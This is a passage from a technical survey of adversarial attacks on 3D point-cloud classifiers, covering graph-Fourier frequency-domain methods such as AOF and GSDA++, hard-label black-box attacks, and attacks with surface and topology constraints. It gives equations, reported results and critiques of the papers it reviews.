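People may not mind rearranged points. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* describes an attack that resamples the surface so that the points are evenly spaced. Participants in its survey saw four clouds at a time and picked the one with the highest quality. They chose the resampled cloud in 1,419 of 1,760 questions, and an unattacked one in 170 of the 880 questions that included one. However, they weren't asked to look for signs of tampering. SI-Adv's clouds also might not do as well, because SI-Adv doesn't keep its points evenly spaced.

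Edges may be less of a problem for tangent attacks than the distance measures suggest. Wang, Peng and colleagues argue in *EIA* that human eyes tolerate changes better at edges than on flat regions. If so, viewers are least likely to notice changes where SI-Adv's assumption fails, at least if the points stay close to the edge.

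## Attacks in the frequency domain, 2022–2023

SI-Adv and ITA choose a direction for each point separately, so one point can still rise while its neighbour sinks. From 2022, several attacks instead used patterns of movement that cover the whole cloud. Patterns that change slowly from neighbour to neighbour bend the object smoothly, while those that change quickly roughen its surface. The graph Fourier transform lets an attacker write the perturbation as a sum of these patterns and choose how much of each to use. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) had explained this transform for data on any kind of network.

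### The graph Fourier transform

An ordinary Fourier transform splits a sound into slow and fast waves, but it needs samples in a regular order. A point cloud has no order, so the attacker first builds a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Each link gets a weight $w_{ij}$. Some attacks set every weight to 1, and others use $\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points and $\sigma$ is a chosen scale, so that closer neighbours count for more. The weights form a matrix $A$, with zeros where there is no link. A diagonal matrix $D$ holds the sum of the weights at each point, and the difference is the graph Laplacian:

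$$L=D-A.$$

Take any list $x$ of one number per point. Multiplying out gives

$$x^{\top}Lx=\sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

so $L$ measures how much the numbers differ between neighbours. Because $L$ is symmetric, it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ of length 1. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k=u_k^{\top}Lu_k$ is then the variation of pattern $u_k$ between neighbours, and it plays the role of a frequency. Sorting the eigenvalues from $\lambda_1=0$ upwards puts the patterns in order from smooth to rough.

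The $x$, $y$ and $z$ coordinates of the points are three such lists. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, the transform and its inverse are

$$\hat P=U^{\top}P,\qquad P=U\hat P .$$

Row $k$ of $\hat P$ contains three coefficients, which give the amount of pattern $u_k$ in each coordinate. The transform loses no information and preserves the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation. According to *Graph Signal Processing for Geometric Data and Beyond* (2020), a suitable graph also concentrates most of the shape in a few coefficients.

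Three points in a row are enough to see how this works. If each link has weight 1, then

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an attack lifts the middle point by 0.3, so the change in height is $(0,0.3,0)$. Each pattern's coefficient is its dot product with this change.

| Eigenvalue | Pattern | Coefficient | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ | 0.173 | $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.1)$ |
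| 1 | $(1,0,-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | $(0,\,0,\,0)$ |
| 3 | $(1,-2,1)/\sqrt6$ | −0.245 | $(-0.1,\,0.2,\,-0.1)$ |

The contributions add up to the original spike. Keeping only the two lowest frequencies leaves $(0.1,0.1,0.1)$, a uniform shift of all three points. Keeping only the highest frequency moves the middle point up and its neighbours down. Each pattern generally covers the whole cloud, so changing a few coefficients moves nearly every point. This makes frequency attacks dense by construction, whereas the earlier attacks only allowed every point to move.

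In a real cloud, the low frequencies can follow the shape of the object instead of only shifting it. If an attacker keeps the lowest 100 of 1,024 frequencies, a spike shrinks on average to $100/1024$ of its height, so a spike of 0.3 becomes a broad bump about 0.03 high.

### AOF

The AOF (Attack on Frequency) attack is designed to transfer between networks. In *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that networks share a reliance on an object's basic shape, but each uses fine details in its own way. An attack on the basic shape should therefore fool other networks too, whereas one that exploits the fine details fools only the network it was made for.

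To test the premise, they rebuilt the ModelNet40 training objects from only the lowest 100 frequencies and classified the rebuilt objects. PointNet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 96.5%, PointNet++'s from 99.8% to 89.4% and DGCNN's from 100% to 88.5%. The low frequencies contain most of the information the networks use, although DGCNN misclassifies 11.5% of the objects without the higher frequencies.

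AOF splits both the cloud and the perturbation at frequency $m=100$. If $U_m$ contains the first $m$ eigenvectors of the clean cloud's Laplacian, the low-frequency parts are

$$P_{low}=U_mU_m^{\top}P,\qquad \Delta_{low}=U_mU_m^{\top}\Delta .$$

The attack then minimises a weighted sum of two misclassification losses:

$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{mis}(P+\Delta)+\gamma\,L_{mis}(P_{low}+\Delta_{low}),\qquad \gamma=0.25,$$

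with no coordinate allowed to change by more than 0.18. The first loss requires the complete attacked cloud to fool the network. The second requires the smoothed version to fool it as well, which the attack can't achieve with fine surface noise because smoothing removes it.

Both losses are untargeted versions of Xiang and colleagues' margin loss, and a wrong class must lead by $\kappa$. For true class $y$, the standard form is

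$$L_{mis}(P')=\max\Big(Z_y(P')-\max_{c\ne y}Z_c(P'),\;-\kappa\Big),\qquad \kappa=30 .$$

The published formula subtracts in the wrong order and has $+\kappa$ where it should have $-\kappa$. On a correctly classified cloud, it would equal 30 and have zero gradient, so the attack would never start.

Each of the 200 iterations has four steps:

1. Split the current perturbation into $\Delta_{low}$ and $\Delta_{high}$.
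2. Compute the two losses.
3. Update $\Delta_{low}$ with Adam while holding $\Delta_{high}$ fixed.
4. Add the two parts together again and clip every coordinate to the limit.

AOF favours low frequencies, but its perturbation probably contains high ones too. Except on DGCNN, the choice of $m$ had little effect on white-box success, even when $m$ was very small. A perturbation built from only a few smooth patterns would be unlikely to succeed so often. The gradient step on $\Delta_{low}$ probably contains high frequencies, which the next split moves into $\Delta_{high}$, where they remain.

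### AOF's transfer between networks

The table shows how often clouds made to fool PointNet also fooled other networks, counting only objects that the other network classified correctly before the attack. AdvPC, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, requires the cloud to remain adversarial after a neural network compresses and rebuilds it. PointConv is another network that combines features from neighbouring points.

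| Attack on PointNet | PointNet++ | PointConv | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 5.01% | 2.06% | 4.22% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 11.1% | 3.62% | 10.7% |
| AdvPC | 30.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| AOF | 57.2% | 36.3% | 29.4% |

AOF roughly doubles AdvPC's rates. The gap between AOF and the two oldest attacks is less informative, because those attacks also penalise distortion and therefore tend to produce small shifts, while AOF can move each coordinate by up to 0.18. Varying $m$ with everything else fixed gives better evidence. At $m=1{,}024$, the "low-frequency" cloud is the whole cloud, so the two losses are identical and AOF becomes an ordinary margin attack. Transfer was lowest there. It also dropped at very small $m$, probably because so few patterns leave too little of the shape to attack.

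A larger $\gamma$ improved transfer but reduced white-box success, especially on DGCNN once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.5. Raising the limit on movement from 0.18 to 0.45 increased transfer from PointNet to PointNet++ by only 1.2 percentage points, presumably because most of the clouds had reached the required margin within the lower limit.

Adversarial clouds made for other networks rarely fooled PointNet. AOF's success rate against it was 14.0% with clouds made for DGCNN and less than 8% with those made for PointNet++ or PointConv. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that perturbations made for PointNet had a larger share of low frequencies than those made for PointNet++ or DGCNN, and they suggest that this difference explains PointNet's resistance.

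Targeted attacks rarely transferred between networks. When AOF altered point clouds to make DGCNN assign a chosen wrong label, PointNet++ assigned that label to only 3.28% of them. PointNet++ still misclassified most of the clouds, labeling only 13.6% correctly.

Transfer also weakened when the receiving network had trained on randomly rotated, scaled, shifted and thinned clouds. Adversarial clouds made on DGCNN lost 51% of their success on PointNet++ and 34% on PointNet, compared with 69% and 37% for AdvPC's clouds. *Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (2024) also aimed to improve transfer, by mixing coefficients from objects of other classes into the attacked cloud.

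### AOF against defences

A smooth bump shifts neighbouring points by similar amounts, so the distances between them hardly change. This leaves little for outlier removal to detect, just as the inflated sphere in the first section left nothing. The results for PointNet fit this explanation. The table gives each attack's best result against any of the three variants of IF-Defense.

| Attack | No defence | Random deletion | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
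|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 37.4% | 18.4% | 9.6% | 10.8% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 100% | 92.1% | 76.4% | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| AdvPC | 100% | 89.6% | 53.6% | 23.1% | 12.6% |
| AOF | 99.9% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 75.4% | 27.9% |

The attack of Tsai and colleagues did better than AOF in three of the 24 combinations of four networks and six defences, including outlier removal on PointNet++ (95.7% against 91.0%). Unlike AOF, it avoids outlier removal by penalising gaps between neighbouring points. IF-Defense stopped most of AOF's clouds on PointNet, presumably because rebuilding the surface can undo some bending.

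AOF's resistance to outlier removal carried over to unseen networks. AOF clouds made on PointNet fooled the other three networks an average of 39.6% of the time without a defence and 33.5% after outlier removal. AdvPC's average fell from 19.6% to 11.1% under the same defence.

### GSDA

The Graph Spectral Domain Attack (GSDA) is designed to produce a perturbation that is hard to see. In *Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks*, Hu, Liu and Hu (2022) first examined what each frequency band contributes. In one airplane, the lowest 32 frequencies held almost 90% of the energy (the sum of squared coefficients), and the lowest 256 held almost 97%. The airplane rebuilt from the lowest 32 had the right overall shape but no fine parts. Adding the middle band restored more detail, but not the engines.

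Hu and colleagues then added noise of 0.2 to 32 consecutive frequencies at a time. Noise in the low band bent the airplane but left its surface smooth. Noise in the middle band made the shape much rougher, and noise in the high band produced outliers but roughly preserved the silhouette. They concluded that an attack should spread small changes over suitable frequencies.

GSDA optimises the coefficients directly and transforms them back to obtain the cloud:

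$$P'=U\,(U^{\top}P+C).$$

Here $C$ contains one learnable change for each of the $3n$ coefficients. The attack minimises cross-entropy for a target class plus $\beta(5D_C+0.5D_H)$, where $D_C$ and $D_H$ are the Chamfer and Hausdorff penalties. GeoA³ uses the same penalties with different weights. The attack runs 500 steps and adjusts $\beta$ in ten rounds of binary search. Since $U$ is fixed and invertible, the attacker can reach exactly the same clouds as by moving points directly. The transform changes the optimiser's path and lets the attacker limit each frequency separately.

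The limit is proportional to the original coefficient:

$$|C_{kj}|\le\epsilon_{max}\,|\hat P_{kj}| .$$

The attack's success rate approached 100% at $\epsilon_{max}=3$, which lets a coefficient change by up to three times its own size. A low-frequency coefficient of 5 could become 20 or −10, enough to wreck the shape, while a high-frequency coefficient of 0.01 could change by only 0.03. The limit therefore mainly restricts the high frequencies, and the distance penalties have to limit changes at the low frequencies.

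GSDA did much better than GeoA³ against outlier removal on PointNet. Its success rate was 91.9% after the defence deleted 1% of the points, 72.5% after 10% and 27.8% after 20%, compared with 83.5%, 31.6% and 11.7% for GeoA³. Varying the number of neighbours in the graph from 5 to 40 made almost no difference. But when Hu and colleagues replaced the graph with a regular grid and used the transform common in image compression, the Hausdorff distance rose from 0.0031 to 0.0415 and only 93% of attacks succeeded.

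### GSDA++ and the low-frequency penalty

The extended version, GSDA++, comes from Liu, Hu and Li (2022), in *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain*. Instead of adding a change to each coefficient, it multiplies the coefficients by a learned filter:

$$P'=U\,\mathrm{diag}(f_1,\dots,f_n)\,U^{\top}P,\qquad f_k=a_k\sum_{l=0}^{4}h_l\lambda_k^{\,l}.$$

The factor $f_k$ scales all three coordinates of pattern $k$. If every factor is 1, the cloud does not change. If every factor is 1.02, the object grows by 2%, as the inflated sphere did. The five numbers $h_l$ define a smooth curve over the frequencies, and each $a_k$ adjusts a single frequency.

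The $a_k$ alone can produce any set of factors, so the curve adds no new ones. But on PointNet, the Hausdorff distance was 0.0028 with both, compared with 0.0047 with the $a_k$ alone and 0.0203 with the curve alone. Using both evidently makes good filters easier to find.

The second change is a penalty on the lowest $b=400$ frequencies. The attack rebuilds the clean and attacked clouds from these frequencies and penalises the difference:

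$$\big\|U_bU_b^{\top}(P'-P)\big\|_2 .$$

This penalty is the $\ell_2$ norm of the change in the 400 lowest-frequency patterns. It pushes the attack towards the other 624, but some low-frequency change can remain. Liu, Hu and Li chose the cut-off because the lowest 400 contain almost 90% of the energy across ModelNet40.

They compared targeted attacks on 250 objects, all with 100% success:

| Attack | $\ell_2$ norm, PointNet | Geometric regularity, PointNet | $\ell_2$ norm, DGCNN | Geometric regularity, DGCNN |
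|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA³ | 0.439 | 0.097 | 0.493 | 0.117 |
| SI-Adv | 0.300 | 0.099 | 0.288 | 0.112 |
| GSDA | 0.174 | 0.082 | 0.216 | 0.113 |
| GSDA++ without the low-frequency penalty | 0.198 | 0.079 | 0.206 | 0.108 |
| GSDA++ | 0.152 | 0.063 | 0.173 | 0.096 |

On PointNet, the filter without the penalty needed a larger shift than the original GSDA, so the improvement there comes from the penalty. It is less clear that the penalty helps because it targets low frequencies. Almost any extra penalty on movement makes an attack move points less, and moving change into high frequencies should make a surface rougher, but GSDA++'s surfaces became smoother. Liu, Hu and Li did not test an equally strong penalty on all frequencies or on the high ones, which would have shown whether the choice of band matters.

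The comparison also leaves out ITA, which needs no transform. Its $\ell_2$ norm of 0.144 and geometric regularity of 0.067 on PointNet are about as low as GSDA++'s.

The other published distances may not be comparable. GSDA's $\ell_2$ norm of 0.174 on PointNet means an average squared shift of 0.00003 per point, and the average squared distance to the nearest original point can't be larger than that. The reported Chamfer distance is 0.0007, so Hu and colleagues probably averaged unsquared distances, although they describe them as squared. But SI-Adv's value of 0.0002 in the extended comparison matches the squared distance that Huang and colleagues had published. SI-Adv's lead over GSDA++ in Chamfer distance (0.0002 against 0.0006) may therefore come only from comparing squared with unsquared distances.

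The two papers also report the size of the change in the coefficients, 3.45 for GSDA and 0.76 for GSDA++. Because the transform preserves length, these should equal the $\ell_2$ norms of 0.174 and 0.152. A likely cause of the discrepancy is that the researchers built a new graph for each attacked cloud. This changes the eigenvectors, so the coefficients they compared belong to different patterns.

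GSDA++ gained only one or two percentage points over GSDA against most levels of outlier removal. In a test of eight attacks against six other defences on PointNet, GSDA++ had the highest success rate against five. Against the sixth, DUP-Net, SI-Adv reached 74.3% and GSDA++ 70.2%.

Liu, Hu and Li also argue that the attack should still work after rotation and scaling, since neither changes which points are neighbours. This keeps the eigenvectors the same, but the classifier receives coordinates, which change. The experimental results are more convincing. After a random rotation, 87.7% of GSDA++'s clouds still fooled PointNet, compared with 51.1% of GeoA³'s. After random scaling, the figures were 84.2% and 39.7%.

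### Low or high frequencies

AOF concentrates on low frequencies and GSDA++ avoids them. Each attack's designers present their choice as an improvement, mostly because they have different goals. AOF is designed to transfer between models, even if this bends the shape. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe AOF's clouds as deformed and suggest that future work could make the perturbation less visible by restricting it to high frequencies, which is roughly what GSDA++ does. In the comparison by Liu, Hu and Li, AOF's $\ell_2$ norm on PointNet was 0.414, nearly three times that of GSDA++.

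Transfer from PointNet fits this division. GSDA++'s clouds fooled PointNet++ 15.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for AOF's, though the experiments used different objects and GSDA++ was a targeted attack. Transfer from DGCNN does not fit, because GSDA++ fooled PointNet++ 84.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for AOF in its own tests. DGCNN and PointNet++ both process small neighbourhoods, so they could share a weakness to fine surface noise, but clouds made on PointNet++ fooled DGCNN only 31.6% of the time. Low frequencies evidently help transfer but are not necessary for it.

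Defenders can filter out high-frequency changes. Liu, Hu and Li trained PointNet on both ordinary and smoothed clouds, and smoothed each input before classifying it. This cut GSDA++'s success rate to 12.6%, while GeoA³ still succeeded 64.9% of the time. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) also builds its defence on low-frequency versions of the cloud.

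High-frequency changes may be harder to see, but this is less certain. *PWAVEP* (2026) describes an experiment that divided the spectrum into ten bands and added a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of 2 to each in turn. Low-frequency perturbations visibly distorted the object, while high-frequency ones looked like fine noise on its surface. The earth mover's distance fell as the frequency rose.

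Part of that fall probably comes from the size of the perturbation. A norm of 2 over 1,024 points means a typical shift of 0.06 per point, about the distance between neighbours. At high frequencies, neighbours move in different directions, so a point often ends up near another point's old position. The earth mover's distance can then match those two positions, which adds little to the total. GSDA++ typically shifts points by only about 0.005, too little for much of this rematching, so at that size the distance might depend far less on frequency.

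Some low-frequency changes are hard to see. The change to the inflated sphere is almost entirely low-frequency, yet nobody would notice it without the original for comparison. A bent airplane wing is easier to notice because people know what wings look like. None of these papers asked people to compare smooth bending with fine noise.

### Mixing spectra when only the label is visible

The attacks above need the victim model's gradients, or those of another network from which the clouds transfer. Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *3DHacker*, used the graph Fourier transform against a victim that reveals only its predicted label. Their attack starts from the object to disguise, the source, and several objects of other classes. It mixes the source's coefficients with those of each other object:

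$$\hat P_{low}=0.85\,\hat S_{low}+0.15\,\hat T_{low},\qquad \hat P_{high}=0.2\,\hat S_{high}+0.8\,\hat T_{high},$$

where $\hat S$ belongs to the source and $\hat T$ to the other object. The low band is the lowest 32 frequencies. The mixture keeps most of the source's basic shape but takes most of its fine detail from the other object. Among the mixtures that receive a wrong label, the attack keeps the one closest to the source and moves it in a straight line towards the source until the label is about to change back.

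From there, the attack follows the boundary between the two labels in search of a point nearer the source. In each of 200 rounds it tries 50 small random shifts $v_i$ and computes

$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\varphi(P'+v_i)\,v_i ,$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one. The sum points roughly away from the region with the correct label. The attack takes a step in that direction and then returns towards the source until it reaches the boundary again. If moving points makes no progress, it tries random changes to the coefficients instead, which can carry it to a different part of the boundary.

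Each object has its own graph and its own eigenvectors, so coefficient 50 of a chair and coefficient 50 of a lamp describe different patterns. Even the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Mixing the coefficients therefore doesn't literally transfer a lamp's details to a chair. It may work mainly because it changes the coefficient at each frequency by a suitable amount.

Mixed spectra gave the attack a better starting point than the alternatives. On PointNet, the final Hausdorff distance was 0.0136 with mixed spectra, 0.0256 with random shifts and 0.0275 with mixed coordinates. The attack always succeeded, but its $\ell_2$ norm was 0.856, more than five times that of GSDA++. It also needed at least 10,000 queries per object for the random shifts alone.

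Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, replaced the fixed mixing weights with learned ones and searched for the boundary along a semicircle instead of a straight line. The $\ell_2$ norm on PointNet fell to 0.811, and success after outlier removal rose from 90.4% to 93.8%. Their settings call for $30\sqrt t$ random shifts in round $t$ over 100 rounds, about 20,000 in total and twice as many as before, although they describe the new search as needing fewer queries.

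## Constraining the whole surface instead of each point, 2023–2026

Most earlier penalties and restrictions apply to each point separately, so a cloud can satisfy all of them and still look wrong. On the example sphere, nearest neighbours are about 0.055 apart. If two neighbours each slide 0.02 towards each other, the gap shrinks to 0.015, and if they slide apart, it grows to 0.095. *FLAT* (2024) addresses this by measuring flux, the net amount by which the shifts point out of a small region. High flux is a sign that the shifts are disturbing the even spacing of the points, so the attack changes their directions to reduce the flux.

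Small shifts can also break an object's symmetry. If an attack widens only the left arm of a chair, the chair becomes lopsided, but its Chamfer distance from the original is smaller than if both arms were widened, because fewer points have moved. To keep an object symmetric about a mirror plane, an attacker has to mirror each point's shift on the other side, so only half of the shifts can be chosen freely. *SymAttack* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that takes symmetry into account.

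According to *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), stronger penalties don't fully prevent outliers because each point can still move independently. From 2023, several attacks therefore used a description of the surface, either to generate the points' movement or to measure how much it distorted the shape.

### Stretching a parameter plane

*Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats an object as a folded sheet. It uses FoldingNet, a network whose encoder compresses the cloud into a list $\theta$ of 1,024 numbers. The decoder $F$ then uses this list to fold a flat grid $u$ of 45 × 45 points into a copy of the cloud.

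The attack stretches the grid before folding it. A small network takes the cloud as input and outputs shifts for 4 × 4 control points in the plane, 32 numbers in all. A thin plate spline, a formula for bending a sheet smoothly, spreads these shifts over the whole grid. The decoder then folds the stretched grid $\hat u$ into the adversarial cloud:

$$\bar P=F(\theta,u),\qquad P'=F(\theta,\hat u).$$

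Training minimises

$$0.2\,\max\big(\pi_y(P')-\tfrac1k,\,0\big)+L_{rec}(P',P)+L_{rec}(\bar P,P),$$

where $\pi_y$ is the probability of the true class among $k$ classes and $L_{rec}$ is the larger of the two one-way squared Hausdorff distances. Since the probabilities add up to 1, another class must exceed $1/k$ once the true class falls below it. With 40 classes, the first term keeps pushing until the true class's probability is below 2.5%, usually long after the label has changed.

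On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of clouds against PointNet and 97.5% against DGCNN. After outlier removal, these rates were still 87.0% and 95.1%, while GeoA³'s rate on PointNet fell from 100% to 42.8%.

It is less clear that stretching the plane is responsible. If the stretched grid stays inside the original square, the decoder puts its points on the same folded sheet as before, so the attack only resamples the surface. The shape changes only if the grid extends beyond the square or the decoder changes. The decoder apparently changes, because Tang and colleagues freeze only the encoder and classifier. If they had frozen the decoder too, the last term of the loss would be constant and serve no purpose. The decoder can therefore learn to distort shapes without any stretching.

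The number of control points also made little difference. On ShapeNet Part, another dataset of computer-designed objects, the attack's success rate against PointNet was 95.8% with 2 × 2 control points and 96.5% with 4 × 4. Classifying the unstretched copies $\bar P$ would have been a useful control, since some of the success could come from FoldingNet's reconstruction errors.

The Hausdorff distance in that test was 0.033 with 4 × 4 control points. If this is a squared distance, as in the loss, the farthest point was about 0.18 from the other cloud, which is large for a deformation the paper describes as tiny. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) argues that the method often produces unnatural distortions because its control points are unrelated to the object's structure.

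### Measuring distortion on a sphere or in small cells

Tang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Constraints for Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds*, went back to moving the points directly and used the surface map only to measure distortion. An invertible auto-encoder $g$ matches each point of the cloud to a point on a simple shape, such as a sphere. The attack then adds a penalty on changes there:

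$$\min_{\Delta}\;L_{mis}(P+\Delta)+\beta_1 D(P,P+\Delta)+\beta_2 D_g\big(g(P),g(P+\Delta)\big).$$

The optimiser still chooses $\Delta$, so no decoder has to recover the points.

However, an object with a hole through it, such as a mug with a handle, cannot be mapped one-to-one onto a sphere without tearing its surface somewhere. *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides space into small tetrahedra and measures changes inside each one. The method splits the top third of cells by combined curvature and density score, then adjusts the corners so that the points lie more evenly within the cells.

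A point $p$ in a cell with corners $v_1,\dots,v_4$ has four barycentric coordinates, which add up to 1 and satisfy $p=\sum_i b_iv_i$. The attack moves the points directly and penalises changes in these coordinates:

$$\sum_{c}\frac{1}{t_c}\sum_{p\in c}\|b(p')-b(p)\|_2,$$

where $t_c$ is the number of points in cell $c$. Suppose a cell has one corner at the origin and the others at 0.2 along each axis. The point $(0.05,0.05,0.05)$ then has all four coordinates equal to 0.25. Moving it 0.02 along the first axis raises one coordinate to 0.35 and lowers another to 0.15. In a cell half the size, the same move would change both coordinates by twice as much.

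With the corners fixed, the change depends only on the point's own shift and the shape of its cell. This penalty therefore applies to each point's movement separately and doesn't connect neighbouring points. It is larger where cells are small, so it penalises changes more heavily in curved and crowded regions.

Tang and colleagues added both kinds of constraint to IFGM and tested the attacks on ModelNet40. Every attack succeeded on every cloud. Chamfer distances are in units of $10^{-4}$, and Hausdorff distances and curvature changes are in units of $10^{-2}$.

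| Victim model and attack | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Geometric regularity | Curvature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, IFGM | 4.04 | 5.57 | 0.314 | 0.78 |
| PointNet, IFGM with manifold constraint | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.119 | 0.48 |
| PointNet, IFGM with lattice constraint | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.122 | 0.19 |
| DGCNN, IFGM | 15.79 | 12.39 | 0.363 | 2.85 |
| DGCNN, IFGM with manifold constraint | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.115 | 0.69 |
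| DGCNN, IFGM with lattice constraint | 1.33 | 0.29 | 0.111 | 0.26 |

The lattice constraint clearly reduces curvature changes more, but the manifold constraint gives lower Hausdorff distances. Comparing them with plain IFGM, which has no distortion penalty, exaggerates the benefit of both. One experiment in the lattice paper replaced the tetrahedra with equal cubes, in which the change in coordinates is just the shift divided by the cube's width. This is close to an ordinary penalty on movement, and it cut the Chamfer distance on PointNet from 4.04 to 1.10. Tetrahedra without subdivision cut it to 0.87, so the cubes achieved over 90% of the same reduction.

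The evidence for the manifold constraint is mixed, even when distortion is measured on the sphere. When IFGM attacked PointNet, the $\ell_2$ norm of this distortion fell from 1.70 to 1.18 with the constraint. But Xiang and colleagues' attack had a distortion of 1.09 without the constraint and 1.32 with it, and distortion was also lower without it on DGCNN and PointConv. The two versions of the attack may have used different settings.

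### Flat regions, contours and local filters

The attack in *Robust Geometry-Dependent Attack for 3D Point Clouds* (2023) uses graph frequencies to split a cloud into a flat, low-frequency component and a high-frequency component that contains the contours. It perturbs the two separately, with one attack on patches and another on single points. It succeeded on every cloud against five networks, including PointNet, DGCNN and a point transformer.

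A graph frequency doesn't identify where on the object a feature lies. For this reason, Liu and Hu (2024), in *Explicitly Perceiving and Preserving the Local Geometric Structures*, use filters that respond to local regions. Their attack, MGA, starts from a matrix that partly averages each point's coordinates with those of its neighbours:

$$T=\tfrac12\big(I+D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}\big),$$

where $A$ and $D$ are the graph matrices from the previous section. Applying $T$ repeatedly blurs the cloud over wider areas. The filters are the differences between successive blurs:

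$$\Psi_0=I-T,\qquad \Psi_m=T^{2^{m-1}}-T^{2^m}\quad(m\ge1).$$

MGA optimises the shifts $\Delta$ directly. For each filter, it penalises the squared difference between the filtered clean and attacked clouds, which equals $\|\Psi_m\Delta\|_2^2$. It also applies the filters several times in a row. MGA uses neither Chamfer nor Hausdorff distance.

Unlike the barycentric penalty, this one connects neighbouring points. It is zero when every point has the same number of links and moves by the same amount, small when the surface bends smoothly, and large when one point rises while its neighbours sink.

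$\Psi_0$ subtracts a local average from each point, so it picks out the finest detail, and the later filters respond to lower frequencies. Liu and Hu mistakenly describe $\Psi_0$ as a low-frequency filter that preserves the basic shape. The mistake affects their explanation more than the attack, because the attack penalises changes in all the filters.

### Hiding deformations in complex regions

HiT-ADV, an attack by Lou and colleagues, deforms the object from a small number of centres. It optimises a shift $\delta_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$ for each centre $c_i$, and these determine how every point moves. Lou and colleagues look for centres in intricate regions because they assume people know how a flat tabletop should look but have no exact expectation for an intricate part.

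To find them, the attack adds two scores for each point. One estimates how much the point contributes to the correct classification, and the other is the standard deviation of curvature among its neighbours. The attack divides the cloud into regions, picks the highest-scoring point in each and keeps the best of these as centres. The published formula for moving the points simplifies to

$$p'_j=p_j+\sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(-\|p_j-c_i\|_2^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(-\|p_j-c_l\|_2^2/2\sigma_l^2\big)} .$$

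Each point's shift is a weighted average of the centres' shifts. The attack penalises large shifts, narrow widths and Chamfer distance, and another term encourages narrower deformations at the more complex centres.

Nearby points receive similar weights, so a single point can't easily become an outlier. But the formula doesn't confine the changes to complex regions, because the weights at each point add up to 1 however far away the centres are. With only one centre, the whole object would move by $\delta_1$. With several, a point on a distant tabletop moves about as far as the centre with the most influence there, and the surface bends most where one centre's influence gives way to another's. Without the denominator, the movement would fade with distance, which seems closer to what Lou and colleagues intended.

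HiT-ADV succeeded on every ModelNet40 cloud against PointNet and DGCNN, and its success rate on PointNet was still 87.9% after outlier removal. A version for 3D printing resamples the cloud before each step and searches for the rotation, scaling and translation that weaken the attack most, so that the attack doesn't depend on a particular arrangement or orientation of the points. Lou and colleagues show printed objects that still fooled the classifier after scanning, but they don't give a success rate.

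### Persistent homology

*Topo-ADV*, published in April 2026, introduces an attack that targets an object's topology, meaning its separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A mug's handle forms a loop, and the surface of a ball encloses a hollow. A point cloud consists only of isolated points, so it has no loops or hollows until something joins the points. Persistent homology joins them at every possible scale and records which features appear.

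Each point can be pictured as the centre of a ball, with all the balls growing at the same rate. At first every ball is a separate piece, and pieces merge when balls touch. If 12 points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.52 apart, so the balls touch at radius 0.26 and form a closed ring. The loop is "born" at 0.26 and "dies" at 1, when the balls fill the middle, so its lifetime is 0.74. Similarly, a hollow is born when the balls enclose an empty space and dies when they fill it.

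Long-lived features usually belong to the object, while short-lived ones tend to come from small gaps between samples. A persistence diagram plots each feature's birth $b$ against its death $d$. To compute the diagram, the attack builds an alpha complex, a collection of points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra that has the same pieces, loops and hollows as the growing balls.

The number of loops changes in jumps, so an attack cannot follow its gradient. It can instead use the gradients of births and deaths. Each birth or death is the radius at which a particular edge, triangle or tetrahedron appears, and that radius depends on the positions of two to four points. For example, if an attacker widens one gap in the ring to 1.0 while keeping the points on the circle, the loop is born at 0.5 instead of 0.26, and its lifetime falls to 0.5. Gradient descent can therefore shorten or lengthen a feature's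 life by moving the points that determine its birth and death.

### Topology as an attack objective

The attack optimises the point shifts directly, with the loss

$$L=10\,L_{cls}+0.001\,(L_{div}+L_{dir})+5\,L_{geom}.$$

$L_{cls}$ is the untargeted margin loss. $L_{geom}$ combines Chamfer distance, changes in normals and curvature, and the difference between each point's shift and the average shift of its neighbours. The other two terms concern topology:

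$$L_{div}=\|\phi(P')-\phi(P)\|_2^2,\qquad \phi(P)=\sum_i(d_i-b_i)\,\psi(b_i,\,d_i-b_i),\qquad L_{dir}=\pm\sum_{k=0}^{2}w_k\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L_k}\ell .$$

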